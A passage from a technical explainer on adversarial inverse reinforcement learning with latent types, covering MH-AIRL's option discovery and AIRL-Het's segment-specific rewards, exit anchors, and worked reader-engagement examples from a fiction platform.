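Removing the context variable hurts performance more than replacing AIRL's discriminator, although the discriminator clearly helps too. MH-AIRL also outperformed PEMIRL and SMILe in all four settings, with the largest differences for the ant and the kitchen. These gains are in imitation, because each method ran a policy it had already learned.

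Chen and colleagues also trained MH-AIRL on demonstrations of a point mass travelling to 100 goals in a maze, moving only horizontally or vertically. It discovered four options, one for each direction. The researchers then used these options to initialize new policies in two other mazes, and the agent learned much faster than agents without them. Because the agent received the true reward for reaching a goal in the new mazes, the test shows transfer of skills rather than of a learned reward.

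### Unlabelled types of people

Economists often have data from people with different preferences but no record of who prefers what. econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types* gives the example of a dataset that mixes viewers who keep watching one category with viewers who soon switch.

A single reward fitted to such a population can give bad predictions even if it matches average behaviour. Suppose half of a site's readers buy the next episode 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, so a single reward fitted to it must be equal for buying and not buying. If a higher price lowers the reward for buying by 1, the pooled model predicts that purchases fall to 27%. The two groups' rates actually fall to 77% and 4%, for an average of 40%.

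AIRL-Het handles this by giving each type, or "segment", its own reward, shaping function and policy. As in MH-AIRL, training alternates between assigning labels and updating the models. The probability that a person belongs to segment z is proportional to

λ_z Π_t π_z(a_t|s_t),

where λ_z is the segment's share of the population. The person's data then count towards each segment's discriminator in proportion to these probabilities.

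Each segment's reward g_z(s,a) depends on the action, so separating the segments is not enough to identify the reward. AIRL-Het therefore adds two anchors: every state has an exit action with zero reward, and exiting leads to a final state where the shaping function h is zero. *Deep PQR* (2020) had already used anchor actions to recover rewards. Economists usually attribute random choices to unobserved shocks to utility instead of an entropy bonus, but Rawat and Rust show that the choice probabilities have the same form under a common assumption about the shocks.

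With the two anchors, the converged score for exiting is −h(s). Setting it equal to log π(exit|s) gives

h(s) = −log π(exit|s),

so the value of a state follows directly from how rarely people leave there. Suppose a reader of the first episode reads on 60% of the time, waits 30% of the time and exits 10% of the time, and exits only 5% of the time from the second episode. Then h is 2.30 in the first episode and 3.00 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading on is

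log 0.6 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00 = −0.90,

and the reward for waiting is log 0.3 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.97. The reader prefers reading on mainly because it leads to a better state. Random transitions can still bias the discriminator, as in ordinary AIRL.

The result also depends on the assumption that leaving is worth nothing. If leaving is actually worth 1 in every state, the other rewards come out 0.1 too low. This doesn't affect predicted behaviour as long as exiting remains the only way to leave, because the error is potential shaping with the same potential in every state except the final one. An exit reward that varies between states is a bigger problem. For example, if leaving is more unpleasant at a cliffhanger, the errors in the other rewards cancel under the current order of episodes but may not if the platform changes it. According to econirl, predictions about an intervention can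 be interpreted only if both anchors remain valid under it. A refund for people who leave would invalidate the exit anchor.

econirl's *AIRL-Het* reports a simulation with two segments, 61 states and the actions read, wait and exit. The method assigned 89.5% of cases to the right segment, and its policies differed from the true ones by at most 0.059 in total variation. Solving each segment's decision problem again under a changed environment gave a largest loss of 0.119 when the transitions changed, compared with 0.015 when the rewards changed and 0.007 when an action was removed. The simulation therefore tests both reward recovery and transfer, and a change in dynamics was the hardest case. The estimator doesn't provide standard errors, which economists usually need to judge how far to trust an estimate.

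econirl credits the method to *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, a 2026 working paper by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. According to the paper's abstract, in Lee's *Selected Abstracts*, they applied it to 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialised-fiction platform. Two segments, one that mostly pays to continue and one that mostly waits for free access, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. The model predicts that free access can increase a user's later purchases and that changing the waiting time can shift readers towards paying.

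Nobody knows these readers' true rewards, but researchers could test AIRL-Het's predictions against real changes in platform policy. Another abstract on Lee's page describes a natural experiment that shortened waiting times for 10,000 series on a US fiction platform. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading. Comparing AIRL-Het's predictions with the results of such an experiment would show whether its rewards transfer to real changes in the environment.
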